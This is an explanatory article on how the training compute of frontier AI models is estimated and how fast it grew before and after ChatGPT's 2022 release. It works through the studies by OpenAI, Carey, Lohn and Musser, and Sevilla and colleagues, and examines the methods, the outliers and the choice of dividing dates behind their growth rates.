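# Growth of frontier AI training compute before and after 2022

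## What training compute is and how its growth is calculated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total for the largest models has grown several-fold every year since about 2010. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that brought language models (programs that learn to predict and produce text) to a mass public. Whether growth then sped up, held steady or slowed depends on which models one counts, which dates one compares and what one includes under training. The answer also depends on estimates, since developers often leave the figure out of their papers.

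*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, defines training compute as the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system, excluding earlier experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI's manual for the database, *Estimation*, counts pre-training, the first and historically largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. It also counts the pre-training of any older model that the developer built on. The database records fine-tuning (later adjustment for a particular use) in a separate column. An operation on 16-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers, although it is less precise. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two FLOP, but some software counts the pair as one and so reports half the total.

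FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. A machine running at one petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) for a day performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Many papers use this amount as a unit, called the petaflop/s-day.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* named three drivers of progress in AI: better algorithms, more data and more compute. Researchers track compute largely because it can be quantified, while algorithms and data are hard to measure over time. OpenAI counted the operations used to train a single model, rather than the size of the largest data centre, because it thought compute per model was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* gives further reasons for publishing the figure: it helps to separate gains due to scale from gains due to new algorithms, it improves forecasts, and regulators can base rules on it. Compute is only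 an input, however, and important results can come from modest amounts of it. OpenAI's examples include the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days.

### Two ways to estimate the compute of one model

A neural network consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that training sets. For each training example the network first computes an output (the forward pass), and the training program then works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass). At every layer the backward pass involves two calculations, one for the layer's own parameters and one for the error to hand to the layer before. Each costs about as much as the forward pass did, so forward and backward together cost about three times the forward pass alone. That gives a formula for counting operations:

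training compute = FLOP in one forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of passes over the data

OpenAI calculated the training compute for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet's developers trained it on 1.2 million images, showing it each image 90 times. The forward pass for one image takes 0.75 billion multiply-adds, or 1.5 billion FLOP.

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

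(These inputs multiply out to 4.9 × 10¹⁷; presumably OpenAI rounded them for print.)

The other method ignores the network and looks at the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and one another, and some work does not divide evenly among them. AlexNet's developers wrote that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics processors, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed a utilization of 33%.

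2 × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two calculations for AlexNet share no inputs, and their results differ by about 7%. The gap is wider for Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 small networks. OpenAI estimated 22 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 31 from the hardware. It claimed only that its estimates were accurate to within a factor of two to three.

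The hardware method is imprecise because utilization varies between training runs. Epoch puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50%, and its figures for individual projects run from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Epoch therefore prefers to count operations whenever a paper gives enough detail. Missing information about number formats can add more uncertainty than utilization does. For example, the developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported one week of training on one named chip but left out the precision of the arithmetic, which leaves the compute uncertain by a factor of four.

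For language models, operation counting reduces to a rule that fits on one line. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two FLOP, and the backward pass brings the total to six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

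6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days

That is more than 600,000 times AlexNet's training compute. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues judged that attention usually took less than 10% of the total compute in the models they looked at.

The rule is still standard in 2026, but newer designs require one correction. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those count. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists the model Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active per token, and 17 trillion training tokens. The active parameters give 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, about thirty times too much. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by producing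 answers and receiving a score for them, needs extra terms because generating and checking the answers also requires forward passes, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains.

### Why closed models are harder

All these calculations depend on disclosed information. OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count and number of training tokens, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety.

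Epoch grades its compute estimates by how uncertain they are. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the recorded one with 90% probability, "Likely" means within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch's example of a Speculative entry is GPT-4, whose training time and hardware it estimated from secondhand reporting. The central estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Taken literally, the Speculative grade implies a 90% range from about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the compute used for GPT-3, to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

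When even secondhand reports are missing, Epoch can estimate a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve relating score to compute for each benchmark, and finds the compute that matches the closed model's scores. Epoch used this approach for leading language models of 2024. A developer with better algorithms gets higher scores from the same compute, so the method would overestimate how much compute it used. Epoch tried to limit this problem by fitting only to models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or better. That helps, but it assumes some knowledge of the closed model's efficiency, which its developer also keeps secret.

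### From single estimates to a growth rate

When compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so plotting the logarithm against time gives a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. For example, OpenAI released GPT-3 in late May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, 2.8 years later. The base-ten logarithms of their training compute are 23.50 and 25.30, a difference of 1.80 orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. Dividing by 2.8 years gives 0.64 OOM per year, and 10 to the power 0.64 is 4.4, so compute grew by 4.4x per year between the two models.

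A growth rate calculated from only two models, like this pair, is unreliable. If the GPT-4 estimate is off by a factor of three, the rate could be anywhere from 3x to 6.5x per year. If it is off by a factor of 31, the full margin for a Speculative estimate, the rate could be anywhere from 1.3x to 15x.

Researchers therefore fit the line to many models at once, by regression:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (time in years)

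Here b is the slope in OOM per year, and 10 to the power b is the growth factor. In a 2024 study of compute growth, Epoch AI used bootstrapping to calculate a 90% confidence interval (90% CI) for each slope. It repeatedly drew a random sample from the same set of models, with repeats allowed, and fitted the line again to each sample. The 90% CI is the range that holds the middle 90% of the resulting slopes.

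Errors in single estimates partly cancel in such a fit. An error shared by all the estimates, such as a utilization figure that is too high throughout, moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that changes over time is more serious because it does change the slope, and bootstrapping the same flawed estimates will not reveal it. The shift from published figures to guesses between GPT-3 and GPT-4 could have introduced such an error.

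Studies report the slope in three units, which can be converted with one formula: doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log(annual growth factor).

| Growth per year | Doubling time | OOM per year | Total growth after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12 months | 0.30 | 16x |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 81x |
| 4x | 6 months | 0.60 | 256x |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 625x |
| 7x | 4.3 months | 0.85 | 2,401x |
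| 10x | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 10,000x |

Growth rates are easier to compare in some units than in others. Doubling times of 6 and 5.2 months sound nearly the same, but they correspond to 4x and 5x per year, which compound to 256x and 625x over four years. Slopes in OOM per year can also mislead when they are rounded. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives them to one decimal place, where a step from 0.6 to 0.7 is the difference between 4x and 5x per year. The paper also gives doubling times, which are the better figures to use.

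Over four years, training compute grows 256-fold at 4x per year and 625-fold at 5x. The difference is large for anyone planning data centres but statistically small, because the ratio of 2.4 is less than the factor of three that OpenAI allowed for a single estimate. Epoch's 2024 study extrapolated from GPT-3 to March 2023 and predicted a largest model of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 4x growth and 3 × 10²⁵ at 5x. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between these predictions and fits either. Telling 4x growth from 5x takes many models or many years, and by October 2026 fewer than four years had passed since ChatGPT's release.

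### Which models to count

A regression also needs a rule for which models to include. The broadest group in common use is Epoch's notable models. A model qualifies if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it achieved a state-of-the-art result on a recognized benchmark, it has historical importance, or it is part of a product with significant use. By May 2024 the database had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010. Many of them are small, and a much-cited academic model trained with little compute lowers the average compute, whatever the largest companies are doing at the time.

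Frontier models are those that ranked among the top N by training compute when they were released. Epoch's 2024 study uses N = 10, and Epoch's online dashboard uses N = 5. The choice has little effect on the study's fitted growth rate for 2010 to May 2024, which stays between 5.15x and 5.44x per year for N from 5 to 20.

The type of definition matters much more. Sevilla and colleagues had earlier picked out "large-scale" models, those with far more compute than others of their time. They say they first chose these models by intuition and then found a statistical threshold that matched the choice. When Epoch applied this type of definition to its 2024 data, it got growth of 3.7x per year, against 5.3x for the top 10 over the same years. That difference is larger than the one between 4x and 5x, and it comes entirely from the rule for inclusion.

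Record-setting models are an even narrower group, in which each model took more compute to train than any model before it. They suit analyses of only the very largest systems. But there are few of them, and one outlier can hold the record for years and affect the whole trend.

Growth can also be calculated for a single company's models. Epoch estimates that the training compute of OpenAI's flagship GPT models grew by 10.9x per year, but this estimate is based on only five models and has a 90% CI of 4.0x to 62.6x. When Epoch included every OpenAI model that had ranked in the company's own top 10, the rate fell to 5.3x per year. Although the GPT series is the best known to the public, it is a poor guide to the growth rate for the field.

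### Where to draw the line between before and after

The obvious dividing date is the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (Wikipedia, *ChatGPT*), which was a product release and did not coincide with the end of a large training run. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training in early 2022.

GPT-4 belongs to the period before ChatGPT if models are dated by when they finished training, but to the period after it if they are dated by release. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, according to the survey *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023). But the system card (a description of a model's risks and safeguards) that OpenAI appended to the technical report states that GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022", three months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's separate edition of the document,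 *GPT-4 System Card*, contains the same sentence.

Some work on the model continued after August. OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement mentions six months of aligning the model, partly with lessons from ChatGPT. The August date therefore most likely marks the end of pre-training, which used most of the compute.

Whether models are dated by training or by release affects how much compute growth falls before or after ChatGPT. On Epoch's central estimate, GPT-4 took roughly 60 times as much training compute as GPT-3. It was trained before ChatGPT came out but released afterward. Epoch's trend studies use release dates, which is sensible because developers announce releases and seldom say when training ended. The studies therefore count GPT-4 as a model from after ChatGPT, although OpenAI had committed to the increase in compute before it knew how the public would respond to a chatbot. So a high growth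 rate in 2023 is weak evidence of any reaction to ChatGPT.

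## 2018 to 2021: the estimate of tenfold growth a year, and the stall that followed

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and compute*, which estimates how fast compute was growing in the largest training runs. It covers 15 systems from 2012 to 2017. The largest, AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, took more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Amodei and Hernandez fitted a line to all 15 systems and found a doubling time of 3.4 months, or growth of about 11.5x per year, which they rounded to a factor of ten. If compute had followed Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, it would have risen only 7x over the period.

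Commentators in 2018 usually quoted a doubling time of 3.5 months, because that was the figure in the first version of OpenAI's analysis. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), a page from a group that researches the future of AI, preserves the original wording, along with a chart caption that gives a best fit of 3.43 months.

Faster chips explain only part of the rise. Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Before 2012, few researchers trained neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs). From 2012 to 2014, most systems used one to eight GPUs, each rated at 1 to 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, each about five times as fast. Adding more would have helped little, because each chip processed its own share of a batch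 of training examples, and the chips then pooled their results to adjust the network. More chips therefore meant larger batches, and beyond a certain batch size, more examples hardly improve the adjustment.

In 2016 and 2017 researchers loosened that limit by learning to train on much larger batches and by turning to methods that split easily into many parallel jobs. In architecture search, a program trains thousands of candidate networks at the same time. In expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, many games run at once, and the network learns from the moves found by searching through possible continuations. Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, and faster connections between chips also helped.

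Amodei and Hernandez thought that growth at this pace could last several more years. Start-ups were designing chips for AI, and researchers could combine new methods of parallel training to multiply their effects. There was also room to spend more, since the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies used most of their neural-network compute to run finished models and could switch some of those chips to training. However, cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics would limit their efficiency. Amodei and Hernandez warned against being confident that the growth would stop soon, but they did not forecast that it would continue.

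A month later, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was less careful when he told two House subcommittees, "We expect this trend to continue" (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). He said that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 hardware start-ups and that existing technology allowed substantial increases in compute every year for at least the next five years.

In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and the perceptron, an early neural network. From then until 2012, the compute behind prominent results doubled about every two years, with little sign of the booms and "AI winters" in the field's funding. The older estimates are rough, and OpenAI aimed only to get the order of magnitude right. Compute that doubles every two years takes 53 years to grow about 100 million times, compared with seven and a half years at a doubling time of 3.4 months. A growth rate that had lasted half a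 century changed within a few years, so five years of data at the new rate were weak evidence of how long it would last.

### The argument from cost

In July 2018, Ryan Carey made the first detailed case that the trend could not last. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a guest post at AI Impacts, he argued that even the richest organisations would soon be unable to pay for it. He based his calculation on how fast the cost of the largest training run was rising, what that run cost in 2018, and the most that anyone could spend.

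With a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years. The price of a computation was falling much more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (His footnotes treat 0.97 years per tenfold rise as if it were 0.97 tenfold rises per year. With that corrected the interval is 1.05 to 1.3 years, and his deadlines move forward by a few months.)

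Carey used $10 million as the starting cost, his rough estimate for AlphaGo Zero including preliminary experiments. The final run would have cost $35 million at Google's public prices, but he guessed that Google's internal costs were about a tenth of those prices. He then set a spending limit for each kind of buyer.

| Buyer | Most it could spend on one run | Time until the trend reaches the limit |
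|---|---|---|
| Largest technology companies | $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google | 3.5 to 4.5 years |
| US government | $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share spent on the Manhattan Project | 5 to 6 years |

Counting from July 2018, this meant the companies would have to drop out between early 2022 and early 2023. If new hardware made compute a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend would last another three to four years, so Carey gave it ten years at most. It could continue much longer only if the economy also grew about tenfold a year. He stressed that these were upper bounds and that growth might stop sooner, for instance if AI research proved less economically useful than people hoped.

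Ben Garfinkel thought OpenAI's figures were a reason to expect less from AI progress, although many readers had taken them as a sign that very capable AI was near. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, another guest post at AI Impacts, which he revised in February 2019, he argued that if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had overestimated how much progress each increase in compute produced. Such fast growth was also less sustainable than they had thought. One should therefore expect progress to slow soon, and to fall short of what people had hoped for by then. Garfinkel noted that people usually interpret rapidly rising inputs this way in other fields, such as drug development, where research spending has grown exponentially but the output of new drugs has not.

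Garfinkel's first step assumes that people had judged the pace of AI progress correctly and had misjudged only the compute. If they had underestimated both, the return on compute needs no revision. Garfinkel himself considered another objection, that AI might need some threshold amount of compute, such as the amount a human brain uses, and that the trend would reach it before the money ran out. Using a middling figure for the brain's requirements, Carey had estimated that simulating a brain for 18 years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, and that the trend would pass this amount within 3.5 years. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make each step of such an argument convincing.

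### The stall

Growth slowed long before spending came near Carey's limits. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer systems to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled after Amodei and Hernandez published their analysis. According to Sevilla and colleagues, he found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI released GPT-3 about 31 months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold in that time.

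A rise of 1.5x in 31 months amounts to 1.2x per year. The rate depends on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero's compute. Carey put it at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3's 3,640 is about twice that, which implies growth of 1.3x per year. Both rates are lower than the 1.4x per year that OpenAI found for the decades before 2012.

Spending on the largest runs may even have fallen. Sevilla and colleagues collected rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar (DeepMind's 2019 program for the computer game StarCraft II) and $4.6 million for GPT-3. The AlphaGo Zero estimate is probably too high if Carey was right about Google's internal costs, but even so, spending was not growing tenfold a year towards $20 billion. Carey correctly predicted that the trend would end soon, but it did not end because of the limit he had calculated.

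Sevilla and colleagues list several possible causes for the slower growth of the largest models between 2016 and 2022, without testing them against one another:

- A worldwide chip shortage raised prices and made the best chips hard to get. It began in 2020, so it cannot explain 2018 and 2019.
- Engineers had to split models that were too large for one chip across many, which is difficult to do efficiently and often takes a dedicated team.
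- Companies may have capped their budgets for single runs.
- Companies may have trained larger models without publishing them, in which case part of the stall is an illusion.

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that shares OpenAI's title, found no stall. It states that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" through GPT-3. But by its own calculation, the trend line stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day of GPT-3's release, over five times what GPT-3 used.

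The disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Lohn and Musser's line, extended back to October 2017 at the same doubling time, is at about 35 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero used more than 50 times that much. GPT-3 fell short of the line by a factor of 5.5, which is easy to overlook on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude. If the projection starts from AlphaGo Zero instead, the shortfall is a factor of about 300.

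Lohn and Musser agreed that the trend could not last, and thought a slowdown might already have begun. They projected that, if the trend held, the largest training run would reach a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021 and cost over $450 million at Google's cloud prices. By June 2026, the largest run would cost more than the GDP of the United States. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, that would delay the date by less than a year.

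### Extending the trend to GPT-4

GPT-4, released in March 2023, allows a test of the tenfold estimate over a longer period. AlphaGo Zero, which came 65 months earlier, used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

65 months ÷ 3.4 months ≈ 19.1 doublings, or growth of about 570,000x

1.6 × 10²³ × 570,000 ≈ 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the extrapolated figure of 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP is roughly 4,500 times too high. It is still some 150 times higher than the top of Epoch's range for GPT-4, about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The extrapolated run would have cost about $480 billion at the price Lohn and Musser used, more than twice Carey's limit for the US government. Compute actually grew by about 2.4x per year from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4.

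Much of the error comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which lies above Lohn and Musser's line by a factor of 50 or more. Extending the line itself to March 2023 still overshoots GPT-4 by a factor of about 80.

AlphaGo Zero was an unusual system to build a forecast on. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, it and AlphaGo Master, also from 2017, took over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. AlphaGo Zero produced its own training data by playing against itself, so DeepMind could keep training it for as long as it was willing to pay for chips. It played 4.9 million games in one training run. The project drew wide attention, but it was not a product whose sales could fund a run ten times larger the following year.

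Five years was also too short a period to reveal a steady rate. The table gives OpenAI's estimates for five of the systems and Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. Where there are two numbers, OpenAI used both estimation methods.

| System | Year | Task | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | Recognising images | 0.0054–0.0058 |
| DQN | 2013 | Playing Atari games | 0.000027 |
| Seq2Seq | 2014 | Translation | 0.085–0.093 |
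| Deep Speech 2 | 2015 | Recognising speech | 0.25–0.30 |
| Google's neural machine translation | 2016 | Translation | 79 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Playing Go | 1,860 |

Compute rose about 50-fold in the little over three years from AlexNet to Deep Speech 2, doubling every seven months. It then rose more than 6,000-fold in the 22 months from Deep Speech 2 to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 1.7 months. About 13 of the 18 doublings between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero therefore came in the last 22 months, just when researchers had worked out how to use far more chips at once. Going from a few dozen chips to thousands was affordable because the starting cost was so low, but repeating that increase meant multiplying a budget that was already in the millions.

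With only 15 systems, a few outliers can also change the slope of the trend line. OpenAI chose systems that "used a lot of compute for their time", yet DQN used 200 times less than AlexNet had a year earlier. The figure for Google's translation system depends on a guess about how much compute the production model's extra data required. OpenAI knew the hardware behind a smaller research version and multiplied its compute by about 32, the geometric midpoint of a range from 10 to 100. When Sevilla and colleagues later fitted 31 models from the same years, their 95% confidence interval for the doubling time was 2.8 to 6.2 months, which is equivalent to growth of about 19x to 4x per year.

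AlphaGo Zero also distorts the trend after 2017. It set the record so high that later models could grow quickly for years without beating it by much. Among language systems, GPT-3 used about 46 times as much compute as Google's 2016 translation system. This implies a doubling time of roughly eight months, which is uncertain because the compute figure for the translation system rests on a guess. Epoch AI estimates that language models took two years to catch up with the AlphaGo systems and pass 10²³ FLOP.

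## 2022: the study of three eras and the rate before ChatGPT

By the start of 2022, OpenAI had measured roughly tenfold growth a year up to 2017, and Lyzhov had found almost no growth after that year. In February, Sevilla and colleagues proposed an explanation for both results. They argued that large companies had been training a separate group of very large models since late 2015, and that earlier analysts had fitted a single trend to these and all other models. Their data stop nine months before ChatGPT came out, so its release could not have influenced which models they chose.

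### The data and the method

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, by much the same criteria that Epoch still uses. Citations take years to build up, so the team used judgement to choose systems from 2020 onwards, the years that matter most for the rate just before ChatGPT.

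The team estimated compute with OpenAI's two methods and counted only the final training run. When a paper left out details, they often assumed 10% utilization and guessed the chip from the year of publication, as Sevilla and colleagues explain in their summary for Epoch. They compared the two methods on a few models and concluded that most of their estimates were within about a factor of two of the true value.

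They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute and bootstrapped the slopes with 1,000 samples. In each sample they also multiplied every estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2. The resulting 95% intervals account for errors in the individual estimates and for which AI models were included. These intervals are wider than the 90% intervals in Epoch's later work.

To sort the models, the team gave each one a Z-score:

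Z = (log compute of the model − mean log compute of models from about the same time) ÷ standard deviation of those models

The study excluded five systems with Z-scores below −2, mostly from new fields such as poker and the card game Hanabi. From 2016 on, it classified models as "large-scale" if their Z-scores were above 0.76, measured against models published within two years of them, and the rest as "regular-scale".

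A cut-off of 0.76 is low, since about 22% of models would lie above it if the logarithms followed a single bell curve. In the study, 20 of the 83 models from 2016 to 2022 did, or 24%. A single ordinary population would produce about that many large-scale models, so other evidence is needed to show a separate group. Sevilla and colleagues pointed to the sudden jump that began with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, and also found that the remaining models kept growing at the same rate before and after the jump.

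### Four times a year or twice

The table gives the study's doubling times with 95% confidence intervals, and the same figures converted to growth per year.

| Period | Models | Doubling time in months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All (19) | 21.3 (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5x (1.3x to 1.6x) |
| 2010 to 2022 | All (98) | 5.6 (5.0 to 6.2) | 4.4x (3.8x to 5.3x) |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale (72) | 5.7 (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3x (2.5x to 6.9x) |
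| Late 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale (16) | 9.9 (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3x (1.6x to 2.9x) |

The interval for regular-scale models is probably too wide. It comes from the study's summary table, in which the fitted line for these models ends at 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That must be a mistake, because compute starting at 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010 and doubling every 5.7 months would reach about 3 × 10²² by 2022. A more detailed table in the same paper gives an endpoint of 2 × 10²² FLOP and a doubling time interval of 4.9 to 6.7 months, or 3.5x to 5.5x per year, for 72 regular-scale models from 2012 on. The wide interval is similar to the one for 2010 to 2016 alone (3.9 to 8.5 months), so the summary table may mix results from two fits.

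Later data support the rate for all models. The September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also gives 4.4x per year since 2010 for notable models, though the two results are not independent because they share the older models. The Epoch summary by Sevilla and colleagues gives a much larger increase, with training compute growing by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. Twelve years at 4.4x per year would multiply compute by only about 50 million. The larger figure presumably compares a small model from 2010 with the largest of 2022.

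Before ChatGPT, training compute grew by either a little over 4x per year or a little over 2x, depending on the group of models. Over six years, these rates compound to about 6,300-fold and 150-fold. The choice of baseline affects whether growth appears to have changed after 2022, because almost any later rate looks like an acceleration compared with the lower one.

Training compute for large-scale and regular-scale models could not have kept growing at both of the rates the study found for 2016 to 2022. In the study's fits, large-scale models began at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and regular-scale models at 3 × 10¹⁸, a gap of about 1,300x. By early 2022 they had reached 6 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²², and the gap was 30x. At the same rates it would have closed around the middle of 2027. Large-scale models are above the average by definition, so either their growth had to speed up or the growth of the rest had to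 slow down. If growth at the top was faster after 2022, ChatGPT would therefore not be needed to explain it.

A single line fitted to all models in each period, ignoring the split, gives growth of 4.8x per year from 2010 to 2016 and 3.5x per year from 2016 to 2022. The intervals for these rates overlap widely (2.7x to 8.4x and 2.3x to 5.5x), so the difference is weak evidence of a slowdown. In the later period, publication date explains only a third of the variation in the logarithm of compute.

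Training compute also grew at different rates in different fields. Between 2009 and 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 4.8 months for language models (5.7x per year) and 6.0 months for vision models (4.0x per year). They found no clear trend for game-playing systems, and their interval includes a decline. By 2021 most of the largest models were language models. This shift could have raised the growth rate among the largest models even if language models kept growing at the same pace.

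### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

Two game-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, have a large influence on the lower rate. Sevilla and colleagues tested this by analyzing record-setting models from 2016 to 2022 with and without them. With both systems included, the paper's text gives a doubling time of about a year, or 2x per year, while its table gives 8.5 months, or 2.7x per year. Without them, the doubling time is 7.5 months, or 3.0x per year.

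The table's figure is more likely to be correct. The fitted line in that row rises from 4 × 10²¹ to 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a little under six years, which is eight doublings, or one every eight to nine months.

The fit that includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero has seven models, while the fit that leaves them out has nine. The count is lower with them because four later systems (AlphaZero, Megatron-BERT, AlphaStar and GPT-3) apparently no longer set records once those two are on the list. This implies that the team's compute estimate was higher for AlphaGo Zero than for GPT-3, whereas Lyzhov had put GPT-3 ahead by 1.5x.

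A fit to seven models is very imprecise. With the two AlphaGo systems included, the interval for the doubling time runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months, or from 37x down to 1.5x per year. Without them, the points lie much closer to the fitted line, and the interval narrows to about 2x to 4x per year. (The paper gives an upper limit of 7.1 months for this second doubling time, which must be a misprint because it is below the median of 7.6.) The training compute of record-setting models had doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016, or 3.2x per year, so there is hardly any slowdown if the AlphaGo systems are excluded. Sevilla and colleagues warned against relying on trends in record-setting models.

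The same problem affects the large-scale group. When the team fitted only large-scale models from December 2017 onwards, after both AlphaGo systems, they got a doubling time of 8.7 months (interval 5.4 to 14.6), or growth of 2.6x per year (1.8x to 4.7x). This range includes the rate for regular-scale models, so these data alone cannot show that training compute grew more slowly for the largest models than for the others.

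Epoch AI left both systems out of its 2024 study of frontier models, on the grounds that they were unusual examples of machine learning and that most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. With them included, the best fit has a sudden slowdown between December 2016 and January 2018 (90% CI), followed by growth of 3.3x per year (90% CI: 2.8x to 4.1x).

The steadier trend depends partly on leaving out the two DeepMind systems. There is a good case for excluding them, since two systems should not decide the trend for a whole field. But they were among the largest training runs, so omitting them removes some of the evidence for a slowdown.

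In a later Epoch AI data table, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master are no longer outliers. The table lists them at 6.5 × 10²⁰ and 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, respectively. The AlphaGo Zero figure is about 1/250 of Carey's estimate and less than a tenth of OpenAI's estimate for Google's 2016 translation system, so by this count AlphaGo Zero set no record. The new figures probably cover only the adjustment of the network and omit the games it played to produce its training data. If so, whether the frontier stalled after 2017 depends on what counts as training.

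### How the study fits with OpenAI's estimate

Sevilla and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's result with their own data. Across 31 systems from September 2012 to December 2017, they found that training compute doubled every 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. OpenAI's high estimate of growth therefore came more from the dates it covered than from its small sample.

From December 2017 to February 2022, the doubling time of training compute across all models was 4.5 months. A single trend line fitted to the whole decade gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, which is longer than for either part of the decade.

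| Period | Doubling time in months | Growth per year | Fitted line, start to end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 | 9.5x | 1 × 10¹⁶ to 1 × 10²¹ |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 | 6.3x | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 1 × 10²³ |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 | 4.3x | 8 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²² |

The last column shows how this can happen. The line for the earlier period ends at 1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the line for the later period starts 20 times lower. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero came out just before the dividing date and pull up the end of the earlier line. The later line starts from a more typical mix of models. Splitting a series just after a peak can show fast growth on both sides, even though compute grew more slowly over the whole period. The same could happen with a split at ChatGPT, which came out shortly before GPT-4.

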